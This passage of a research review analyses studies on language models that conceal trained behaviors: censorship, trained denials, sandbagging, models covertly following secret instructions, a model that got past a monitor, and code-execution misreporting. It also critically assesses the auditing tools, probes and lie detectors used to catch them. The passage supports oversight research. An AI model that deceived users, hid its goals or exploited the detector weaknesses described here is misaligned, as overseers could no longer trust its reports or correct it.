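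Some of these methods may weaken the censorship without making the model more honest in general. Filling the conversation with random chat also helped, as did fine-tuning on Alpaca's everyday instructions, perhaps because the new training overwrote some of the old. But honesty fell when Casademunt and colleagues trained on the same instructions with answers written by a DeepSeek model. Those answers may have carried over DeepSeek's own censorship, or they may have differed in some other way.

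Evidence that a model has learned the facts doesn't prove that it is concealing them. A model that learned from both Chinese state media and foreign reporting could repeat either account without treating one as true. The strongest evidence against this explanation is that the Qwen models, when grading their own answers presented as another model's, distinguished truthful from untruthful ones almost as well as an uncensored OpenAI model did. The test left out answers on which the researchers' measures of honesty disagreed, which probably made grading easier.

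The 8B model did much worse when asked directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate. It answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. Apparently it could recognize a falsehood but not report it as its own. Concealment training might cause this kind of distorted self-report. But the model was not compared with a version that never learned to censor, so the cause could equally be a general weakness at judging its own answers.

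### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that censorship might affect a model's other work, which Casademunt and colleagues did not test. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, gave DeepSeek-R1 nonpolitical coding tasks, but sometimes added a detail to the system prompt about who the code was for. R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases without such a detail, and in 27.2% when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet.

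CrowdStrike collected 30,250 answers from each model, but these covered 121 different system prompts. Each prompt came with 50 tasks, repeated five times, which makes 250 answers. The two rates therefore seem to represent about 48 and 68 vulnerable programs. If the answers were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250} + \frac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250}} \approx 0.038$$

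The difference of 8.2 percentage points is only just statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 16 points, and five answers to the same task aren't really independent. In a comparison of 120 prompts with one baseline, about six should pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. CrowdStrike reports several significant results and doesn't mention correcting for the number of comparisons. Chance is a less convincing explanation if the significant prompts share a theme, and they included mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong. Combining all the prompts that mention Tibet would give a more reliable estimate.

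The prompt with the 27.2% rate also differs from the baseline by mentioning both Tibet and an industrial control system. A fairer comparison would be a prompt about an industrial control system based in the United States. CrowdStrike's list of phrases includes both parts of that prompt, but the article gives no rate for the combination. The article also gives rates for two Western models only on prompts without added details, so readers can't tell whether mentioning Tibet affects those models too.

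A language model graded the code, and its grades matched a human's on 91% of 85 answers. Random grading errors would tend to hide a real difference, but a bias could create a false one if the model graded code more strictly when a comment mentioned Tibet or when the code controlled industrial machinery.

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. In one version, anyone could open the page for managing users' accounts without logging in. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, including missing or insecure password protection in 35% of the versions. A website for football fans had milder flaws, but the article doesn't give the number of versions tested or how often the flaws occurred.

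CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train R1 to write insecure code, and suggests emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behavior in other areas. On this account, training R1 to follow the Communist Party's line taught it negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which then made it behave badly in general. DeepSeek had a reason to train R1 this way, because Chinese rules require AI services to adhere to "core socialist values".

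R1 could also have learned negative associations from ordinary text about conflict and repression, without any censorship training. Or the poor code could come from a partial refusal. R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. Its written reasoning sometimes included a plan for a detailed answer and a remark that helping "might be against policies", followed by a refusal. CrowdStrike ran the model directly, without DeepSeek's app, so an external filter can't explain these refusals. If the same tendency makes R1 less thorough when it does comply, the insecure code would be a side effect of learning to refuse and might have nothing to do with dishonesty.

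One comparison is evidence against censorship as the cause of the insecure code. CrowdStrike found similar and often stronger effects in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's answers. Casademunt and colleagues had considered using that model but rejected it because it produced falsehoods about sensitive subjects significantly less often than R1. If censorship caused the insecure code, the less censored model should probably have shown a weaker effect. The Llama model may have learned R1's associations without its falsehoods, but nobody has tested this.

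A matched control would require two copies of the same base model. One would learn censored answers about Tibet and the other accurate answers to the same questions, with all other training identical. Both would then write code for clients in Tibet and in a place that isn't politically sensitive in China, such as Peru. If $F$ is the share of programs with severe flaws, the effect of censorship is

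$$(F_{\text{censored, Tibet}} - F_{\text{censored, Peru}}) - (F_{\text{accurate, Tibet}} - F_{\text{accurate, Peru}})$$

Suppose the censored model's rates are 27% for Tibet and 20% for Peru, and the rates for the model that learned accurate answers are 24% and 19%. The gap between Tibet and Peru is seven points in the censored model and five in the other, so censorship accounts for only two of the seven points. Researchers could use a stricter control by replacing Tibet with an invented region, about which neither model would have any earlier associations.

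CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises them at the end of the article, so it benefits when customers worry about AI coding tools. But it published its list of phrases, which would help others repeat the test with their own tasks. R1 dates from January 2025, and DeepSeek had released several other models by the time the article appeared that November. The article gives no results for them, so its figures shouldn't be applied to current models.

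### Denials of preferences and experience

Assistants from many companies deny having preferences, feelings or consciousness. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (DeTure, 2026) measured how often this happens in 4,595 conversations with 115 models. DeTure is an independent researcher who credits Anthropic's Claude as a coauthor. DeTure first asked each model what creative writing prompt it would choose purely for its own enjoyment. The model then responded to that prompt, described the "texture or quality" of its thinking during the exercise, and rated it on 16 scales, such as cool to warm and automatic to intentional.

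Another language model labeled the first and last answers. A denial scored 1 and a hedge 0.5, and the conversation's denial rate was the average of the two scores. For example, a model that denied having preferences and then hedged in the survey would score 0.75. The table shows only outright denials.

| Models | Denied having preferences | Denied experience in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| All 115 | 11.4% | 18.0% |
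| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 85% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 family | 82–95% | 82–95% |

Meta's Llama models almost never denied either. DeTure takes such differences between companies as a sign that they decide whether to train denial. That is plausible, but the study observed only the models' answers. A model could also learn to deny having feelings from the many chatbot conversations on the internet, without its developer intending it. OLMo-2, which had denial rates of 82–87%, could help settle this because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its training data. Researchers could look for denials in the data, remove them and retrain the model, which would also give them a matched control.

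DeTure acknowledges that the study can't show the denials are false, and says the benchmark measures only whether a model's statements are coherent. The statements may also be more coherent than they appear, because a model can choose a writing prompt when asked and then deny that the writing felt like anything without contradicting itself. The survey also differs from the opening question because its scales presuppose an experience to rate. This difference could explain why GPT-5.1 rarely denied having preferences but usually denied having experience.

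Models that began with a denial denied again in the survey 52–63% of the time, compared with 10–16% for the others. This correlation may mostly reflect differences between models, rather than an early denial making a later one more likely in the same model. Seven models denied often at both points, and with about 40 conversations each, they could account for up to 280 of the 298 conversations that contained both denials.

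DeTure also argues that denial is superficial, because models that deny having preferences still choose prompts with themes such as thresholds, erased memories and archives. A language model identified these themes in 100 prompts from conversations that began with a denial. Without the same analysis of prompts from other conversations, it is hard to tell whether the themes are related to denial or just common in AI-written fiction. The models that began with a denial also chose prompts openly about consciousness less often, 30.8% of the time compared with 53.2%. Training might have suppressed only the vocabulary, as DeTure believes, or it might have made the models less inclined toward the subject itself.

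DeTure argues more broadly that a model trained to misreport its inner states can't be trusted to report its intentions or capabilities either, but the study did not test this. DeTure bases the claim on experiments in which training on insecure code or bad advice caused wider dishonesty. The code and advice in those experiments were clearly flawed, whereas nobody knows whether a model that denies having experiences is wrong. This difference could matter, because when Li and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to admit false answers, its honesty transferred well to hidden objectives only if the admissions matched what it believed. Similarly, training a model to say "I have no feelings" might not teach it to lie if it represents that statement as true.

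DeTure proposes checking whether models with high denial rates also give less faithful accounts of their reasoning. A correlation would be hard to interpret, because Qwen and Llama models differ in much more than how often they deny having experiences. DeTure's other proposal, which is better, is to train a model to deny consciousness, or to stop denying it, and then measure how accurately it reports unrelated facts about itself. The control could be a copy trained on the same number of short, equally confident answers about something else.

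### Confidential instructions

Businesses that build products on a language model often want to keep their instructions to it private. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, made such privacy the default. A model had to refuse to discuss confidential instructions, but normally without lying. For example, if a model was instructed never to use the word "delve" and a user asked whether its instructions included that word, it was supposed to decline to answer, because "no" would be a lie. The Spec allowed lying only as a last resort, in cases such as a trick question where even a refusal would reveal the secret.

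Under the same version, when a developer's instructions conflicted with a user's request, the model was not to apply the instructions quietly in a way that misled the user, unless they were explicitly marked as confidential. For example, if a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles, the model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometers.

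OpenAI has acknowledged that secrecy rules can lead to deception. On the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), Jason Wolfe, a researcher on the company's alignment team, said earlier versions of the Spec had strongly protected developers' instructions. In controlled tests, models that were supposed to follow these instructions and keep them secret could covertly follow them against the user's wishes. Wolfe said OpenAI had not seen this in deployed products and had since placed honesty above confidentiality. The October 2025 version still contained the exception for confidential instructions, so the change may have come later or left some exceptions in place.

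OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published the same day as the podcast, doesn't mention this conflict, but warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave unexpectedly in new situations. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) lists honesty and transparency among the five, and finds that the order of authority, in which developers rank above users, was fundamentally unchanged.

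Wolfe's account comes from a developer describing its own models, but he didn't say how often the behavior occurred, name the models, or describe a control. The behavior may also be obedience rather than a sign that dishonesty has spread, since a model that must follow an instruction the user wouldn't want, and must also hide it, can deceive the user just by obeying both rules. To test whether the dishonesty goes further, OpenAI could train one model to follow developers' instructions and keep them secret, train another to follow the same instructions openly, and compare how honestly the two answer when they have no confidential instructions.

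## Detecting concealment through its side effects

A model trained to deny a habit is unlikely to admit it to an auditor. If that training also changed something else about the model, the auditor might notice the change without knowing about the habit. Such a change could support three different claims, and each needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Comparison that would support it | Likely false alarm |
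|---|---|---|
| Someone fine-tuned the model | The original model | Few, but the claim is true of almost every released model |
| The model conceals something | A matched control without the concealment | Harmless training that leaves similar traces |
| Its dishonesty has spread | The same control, tested on subjects unrelated to the secret | Ordinary mistakes and evasions |

Researchers usually want to know whether a model conceals something, but many have compared concealing models only with the originals.

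### Reading unrelated stories

Ashok and colleagues tried to detect concealing models using short stories unrelated to the hidden subject. They trained a small Llama model to classify each story as written by an honest or a concealing model. An auditor would collect stories from a suspect model and judge it to be concealing if the classifier flagged most of them.

In the easier version of the test, the classifier was trained on stories by the model under audit. In the realistic version, it was trained only on stories by other models that hid other subjects. For example, the classifier used to audit a Llama model that hid its knowledge of athletes was trained on stories by Mistral and Gemma models that hid their knowledge of politicians, cities, wars or philosophy. Even in the realistic version, the classifier's accuracy was above 95% on models trained to conceal. On models that were only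 instructed to conceal, its accuracy was at most 73% in the easier version, and it usually failed in the realistic one.

The classifier did no better than chance on Llama 3 70B, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-5, even in the easier version. It gave every story the same label. But these large models were only instructed to conceal information, not trained to, so the result doesn't show that size hides the effects of training. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, those trained with DPO were easy to recognize at every size, while larger instructed models were harder to recognize than smaller ones.

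All the "honest" stories came from base models that had not been fine-tuned. The classifier may therefore have learned to recognize fine-tuning, or the less fluent and more repetitive writing that this fine-tuning produced. Ashok and colleagues themselves attribute the classifier's success to how destructive the training methods are. Adding stories from matched controls would show whether the stories contain any sign of concealment beyond these effects.

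Ten computer science students also tried the task after seeing labeled examples. They were right 70% of the time about a trained model and 64% of the time about an instructed one. If each student judged ten stories per model, the standard error of the 6-point difference is about 6.6 points, so the two models may have been equally hard to judge. The students' agreement with one another about the instructed model was only slightly above chance.

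### How often a flag would be right

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if few models conceal anything. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 released models conceal something, and that a classifier misses 2% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 98 concealing models and 198 others, so about a third of its flags are correct. With both error rates at 27%, which matches the best result on instructed models if errors are equally common in both groups, fewer than 3% of flags would be correct.

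A second test with the same 2% error rates would narrow the 296 flagged models to about 96 concealing models and four honest ones, but only if the two tests make their mistakes independently. If both tests respond to fine-tuning, they would tend to flag the same honest models, and the second would add little.

The 2% false-alarm rate may also be too low, because researchers measured it on models that had not been fine-tuned, and almost nobody releases such models. If the classifier flagged half of all harmlessly fine-tuned models, only about one flag in fifty would be correct.

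An older test detects lying by checking a model's answers to a fixed list of unrelated yes-or-no questions for a pattern typical of liars. When Ashok and colleagues adapted it to their setting, it wrongly classified the unmodified Llama 3 70B as a concealer.

### Traces of the training subject

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for changes in its activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its original on the same 10,000 samples of random web text. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations in a middle layer:

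$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{fine-tuned}}_{i,j} - h^{\text{original}}_{i,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{i,j}$ is the list of activations at token $j$ of sample $i$, and $N$ is the number of samples. Although the web text had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, the average difference still reflected what the model had been trained on. The researchers inserted this difference into a prompt that makes a model repeat words and recorded which words came out. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks" and "investments". The researchers also added a scaled-up version of the difference to the model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model promoted high-growth shares.

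They then gave these results to an investigator based on GPT-5, which could also send the model five prompts. It identified the general subject of the training for 91% of 33 models. An investigator that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. The 33 models included six Taboo models and six with emergent misalignment. Chatting alone revealed a lot about the Taboo models, because they openly describe the game they are playing.

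Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can reduce its errors by representing "baking" all the time. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the direction of $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's. As expected, this made the model worse at predicting its fine-tuning data. Two of the three models tested also became better at predicting ordinary web text, so the trace had slightly harmed their predictions on unrelated material.

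The strength of the trace depends on how narrow the training data is. Twenty of the 33 models were trained on false facts about subjects such as baking and were not trained to conceal anything. Mixing in web text equal to a tenth of the training data weakened the trace considerably, and when the amounts were equal, no investigator's descriptions averaged more than 2 out of 5. Broad chat training left almost no trace. A developer who mixed concealment training with plenty of ordinary data could therefore accidentally hide what that training was about, although some models learned the intended facts less well from mixed data.

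### Speed of learning as evidence

A model that already has a hidden habit may also learn to display it openly faster than other models do. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, tested this by fine-tuning models on blatant examples of a suspected behavior while updating only a small, random share of the weights. They measured

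$$R_p = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

where $e_p$ is how strongly the model displays the behavior after training a share $p$ of the weights, and $e_1$ is the result after training all of them. With too few weights, no model learns anything. With too many, every model learns the behavior and the difference disappears.

Their first experiment has unusually good controls. Five models behaved badly in some way, such as leaving out obvious risks, only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review their answers. Five control models were trained to behave well in every case. None of ten attempts to draw out the bad behavior, including supplying the opening words of an answer, distinguished the two groups. After training 5% of the weights, each model with a hidden behavior displayed it more strongly than its control.

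The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3 14B, the unmodified model they are based on. All seven had learned to conceal through KTO. The training examples displayed behaviors related to the hidden ones, rather than the hidden ones. For a model skeptical of AI regulation, for instance, the examples contained arguments for deploying powerful AI quickly. This comparison is weaker because the AuditBench models differ from Qwen in everything they learned, not only concealment. Kane and colleagues also selected models whose behavior was clearly stronger than Qwen's.

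Another test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a released model that sometimes claims to have run code it can't run. With 5% of the weights trained, $R_p$ was 0.64 for this behavior and 0 for both lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. However, developers normally train models against anger and drug recommendations, and that training may be what makes those two behaviors hard to learn.

These experiments all test for a tendency, which the model may or may not be trained to deny, rather than for concealment itself. The auditor has to suspect that tendency before choosing the examples. Kane and colleagues have also not compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

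### Probes on unfamiliar lies

A lie detector has a more direct target, since it is supposed to recognize when a model asserts something the model represents as false. Researchers often evaluate detectors by AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen truthful answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Kretschmar and colleagues (2025) introduced Liars' Bench, a collection of lies told for different reasons and about different things, and found that detectors that worked on one kind often failed on another. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested seven types of probe on four of the benchmark's datasets, using a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. For each dataset, the table gives the AUROC of a standard probe trained on other data and of a probe trained on half of that dataset and tested on the other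 half. Both probes read a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

| Kind of lie | Trained on other data | Trained on the same set |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself in a persuasion game | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.95 |

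The last column shows that the activations contain information that separates lies from truthful answers within each set. Its scores are an optimistic upper bound, because a probe can exploit peculiarities of the set it was trained on, and a follow-up question about deception also helped this one. The other six probes averaged between 0.41 and 0.48 across the four sets and two depths.

A score of 0.13 is far from random because it means the probe consistently ranks lies below truthful answers. Reversing the probe would make it quite accurate, but an auditor who doesn't already know the answers can't know when to reverse it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes one way a probe can end up reversed. If it is trained only on conversations in which the model is expected to tell the truth, the true answer and the expected answer are always the same, so the probe may learn to recognize either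 one. When a model is instructed to lie, the expected answer is false, so a probe that perfectly detects expected answers will be wrong about the truth every time. Moustafa and colleagues trained their probes on lies as well, so this may not be what happened to theirs.

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, an Anthropic study, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained whole models as lie detectors instead of training probes. They collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families, eliciting lies in 12 settings that included flattery, threats, role-play and tasks where models underperform on purpose. They then trained Gemma 3 models to answer whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training.

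When detectors did transfer, they transferred between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to read pictures made of text characters also worked on models that deliberately played bad chess, perhaps because both involve claims of inability. Training on more kinds of lie at once did not help. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, scored 0.98–0.99 without any detector training, but many of these lies contradict something in the transcript, and a false denial of a trained-in habit may not.

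### Lies that come from training

The important test of a detector for concealment training is whether it still works when the prompt contains no instruction to lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models based on Qwen 3.5 and 3.6, each with 27 billion parameters, to have a hidden behavior and deny it. The models mention the behavior in their written reasoning before denying it in their answers, which is some evidence that the denials are lies and not mistakes. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared.

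| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A language model that could read the reasoning scored 0.82, but this is partly circular because the researchers had used the reasoning to select the lies.

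The drop looks less severe by AUROC, which fell from 0.91 to 0.75 for the first probe. The probe still usually scored lies above honest answers, but the cutoff Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary chat no longer separated the two. For the "did you lie?" probe, the same kind of lie was harder to detect when it came from training than when it came from a prompt. The probe's accuracy was 0.85 when they prompted the original model to hide the user's gender.

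*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a related failure in a detector that separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly. The detector caught only 9% of the lies that an 8-billion-parameter model told without being instructed to, and 2% of those told by a 70-billion-parameter model. The paper describes the missed lies as subtle, so the detector may not be the only reason they were missed.

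More recent results are much better. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 conversations of 28 types, in which each lie contradicts something already in the conversation or well known. They tested the probes on seven of Cooney and colleagues' models and one of their own. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that hide the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that underperforms at math.

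This test isolates concealment better than the story classifier does, because it compares a model's false denials of its own goal with its true denials of goals it doesn't have. Both come from the same weights, so fine-tuning alone can't explain a difference between them. The probe also reached an AUROC of 0.995 when two models denied the same goal and only one had it, which makes it less likely that the probe only responded to a subject from the model's training. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies whose written reasoning revealed the goal, then removed the reasoning before testing the probe, so lies that a model tells without reasoning about its goal may be harder to detect.

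Much of this signal is also available without a probe. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two replies. This measure had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight models, versus 0.908 for the probe. The probabilities can therefore be used to detect false denials even when the model keeps denying its goal.

How well the probe works also depends on the role the model is playing. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model to steer business customers toward a fictional company called Bird Labs and to behave normally with free users. The probe caught 94% of false denials with business customers, at a false-alarm rate of 2%, but only 2% with free users. An auditor who never triggered the business role would therefore have missed almost all of them. The researchers suggest that the model may not represent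 itself as having the goal when it talks to free users.

### Why the labels are uncertain

Every one of these scores depends on someone correctly deciding which answers are lies. Smith and colleagues argue that making this judgment is the main obstacle to detecting strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. In their comparison with animal behavior, an opossum that plays dead misleads predators by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what an opponent might conclude. A dog that whines at the door in order to play outside could be acting on instinct or on what its owner might conclude. The owner could learn more by acting skeptical and watching whether the dog changes its approach.

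The same problem arises with a model that was rewarded for favoring loan applicants of certain nationalities but penalized for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide the reason, or it might have acquired a habit of writing more critically about some nationalities. Its summaries alone can't show which explanation is right, so researchers would have to change what the model believes about the monitor and see whether the summaries change.

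Detecting false statements avoids the question of intent, but researchers still have to know what the model believes. Hopkins and colleagues asked each question neutrally, then again under pressure, and looked for a contradiction. When GPT-5 reviewed the results with access to the correct answers, about 25% of the labels changed. Some models had given different answers by chance, and others may have adopted a different belief along with a role. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a kind of lie detection.

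A low score on trained concealers can therefore mean that the detector failed or that the models weren't lying. The second explanation may apply to the model that underperforms at math, where the probe did poorly. Its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model's bad math, perhaps because the model hadn't recognized the habit as its own until then.

### Whole audits

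Audits combine many clues, so they may succeed where a single detector fails. Sheshadri and colleagues ran AuditBench's automated investigator, which is based on Claude Haiku 4.5, 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools. The investigator's success rate was 35.5% with conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which has another model write many text openings for the suspect model to continue.

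Some clues came from behavior the concealment training had not covered. One model gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, which conversation alone rarely revealed. When the investigator had the model write users' messages instead of answers, it often invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the versions that had learned to conceal through SFT.

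KTO makes most of this detection harder. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models that had learned their behavior from documents and concealment through SFT, but only 22.2% on models that had learned from transcripts and then been trained with KTO. Tools that read or change activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the document-trained SFT models but lowered it by about 3.5 to 4 points on the KTO models.

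Herbster and colleagues, however, got better results by applying their own method of pushing activations toward honesty to the document-trained models. With this method, the investigator succeeded in about 83–91% of audits, compared with 42–44% without it and 35–39% with AuditBench's original honesty tool. The improvement held for both SFT and KTO models, so the original tool's failure was not evidence that the models' secrets were undetectable.

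These success rates don't measure false alarms. Every AuditBench model has a hidden behavior, and the investigator has to make ten guesses whether or not it finds convincing evidence, so it would make ten false accusations against an honest model. Running it on the original Llama model and counting how often its guesses match each of the 14 behaviors would show how much of its success comes from guessing commonly suspected behaviors such as flattery.

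An auditor can sometimes identify a model trained to conceal information by behavior that has nothing to do with concealment. Before AuditBench's data error was corrected, for example, an auditor could have identified its KTO models very reliably by the user messages they invented.

### Training a second model to confess

Some methods train a model to report hidden behaviors. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B into hundreds of models with known behaviors. They then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made each model describe its own behavior when asked. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs when this adapter was added to AuditBench models it had not been trained on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. Both figures come from an earlier version of the benchmark.

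They also tried it on two models that Taylor and colleagues had trained to hide their abilities. Those models mentioned deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers, but AuditBench models that don't deliberately underperform also mentioned it in 15.8%. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming. That is far from proof, but it is a reason to investigate further, especially since ten earlier methods had failed on these models.

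Prasanna and colleagues had the suspect model, the teacher, answer everyday requests, then trained a fresh copy of Llama 3.3 70B, the student, to imitate the probabilities behind those answers. Under the prompt that forbade denying a secret goal, students of the SFT models named the hidden behavior in 65% of answers on average, compared with 22% for their teachers. Given three answers from a student, a language model that hadn't been told the behaviors identified at least the topic in 78% of attempts, compared with 38% when the answers came from a teacher.

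For most behaviors, the students did not learn mainly from obvious examples. Prasanna and colleagues removed every training answer that displayed the hidden behavior, and the confession rates hardly changed. One teacher becomes more excitable as a conversation goes on, which a single answer can't show, yet its students confessed to this more than 80% of the time. The teacher's answers to unrelated requests must therefore contain some information about the secret, in a form that a copy of the same base model can learn.

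The students might have invented their confessions, so the researchers repeated the procedure with a control teacher that had no hidden behavior. Its student named 12 of the 14 behaviors in at most 1.5% of answers each. It named the other two, building an emotional bond with the user and self-promotion, in 16.5% of answers each, compared with 100% and 97% for the students whose teachers had those behaviors. A confession to either is therefore only about six times as likely when the teacher has the behavior. The figures for the students of teachers with hidden behaviors are somewhat exaggerated because they are the highest reached at any point in training, but the researchers chose the control student's figures in the same way.

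The method works poorly with some teachers and students. Students of KTO models confessed in only 7% of answers, and those confessions came mainly from four of the behaviors. A smaller Llama student (8 billion parameters) confessed in 18% of answers, even with SFT teachers. The auditor therefore needs a student that shares the suspect model's base, which an outsider may not have.

A student's confession is evidence of the teacher's behavior, but not of concealment. The decline in some students' confessions as training continues may be better evidence of concealment, because it largely disappeared when the teacher had the same behavior but no concealment training. That comparison doesn't control for the extra training the concealing teachers received, but it comes close to isolating the effect of concealment.

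### Searching for wider dishonesty

Finding a hidden behavior, or even catching a model falsely denying it, doesn't establish that the model lies about anything else. To establish that, an auditor would have to test the model's honesty on other subjects and compare it with a control. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes could let an auditor do this with little effort. On questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, the probes separated truthful from deceptive answers with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest of six models.

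Comparing two models also reduces the problem of false alarms. Suppose a probe catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest answers, and an auditor runs it on 10,000 answers from each model. Suppose also that the control lies in 0.5% of its answers and the concealing model in 1.5%.

| Model | Lies flagged | Honest answers flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control | 45 | 199 | 244 |
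| Concealing model | 135 | 197 | 332 |

Most flags are false alarms for both models, so the auditor couldn't conclude from a flag that a particular answer was a lie. But the totals differ by 88, and chance would usually produce a difference of about 24 or less. This comparison assumes that the probe has the same false-alarm rate on both models. Cooney and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning can shift a probe's scores, so the auditor would first have to measure that rate on answers from each model that are known to be honest. If concealment training raised the rate from 2% to 3%, the concealing model would get about 100 more flags even if it lied no more often.
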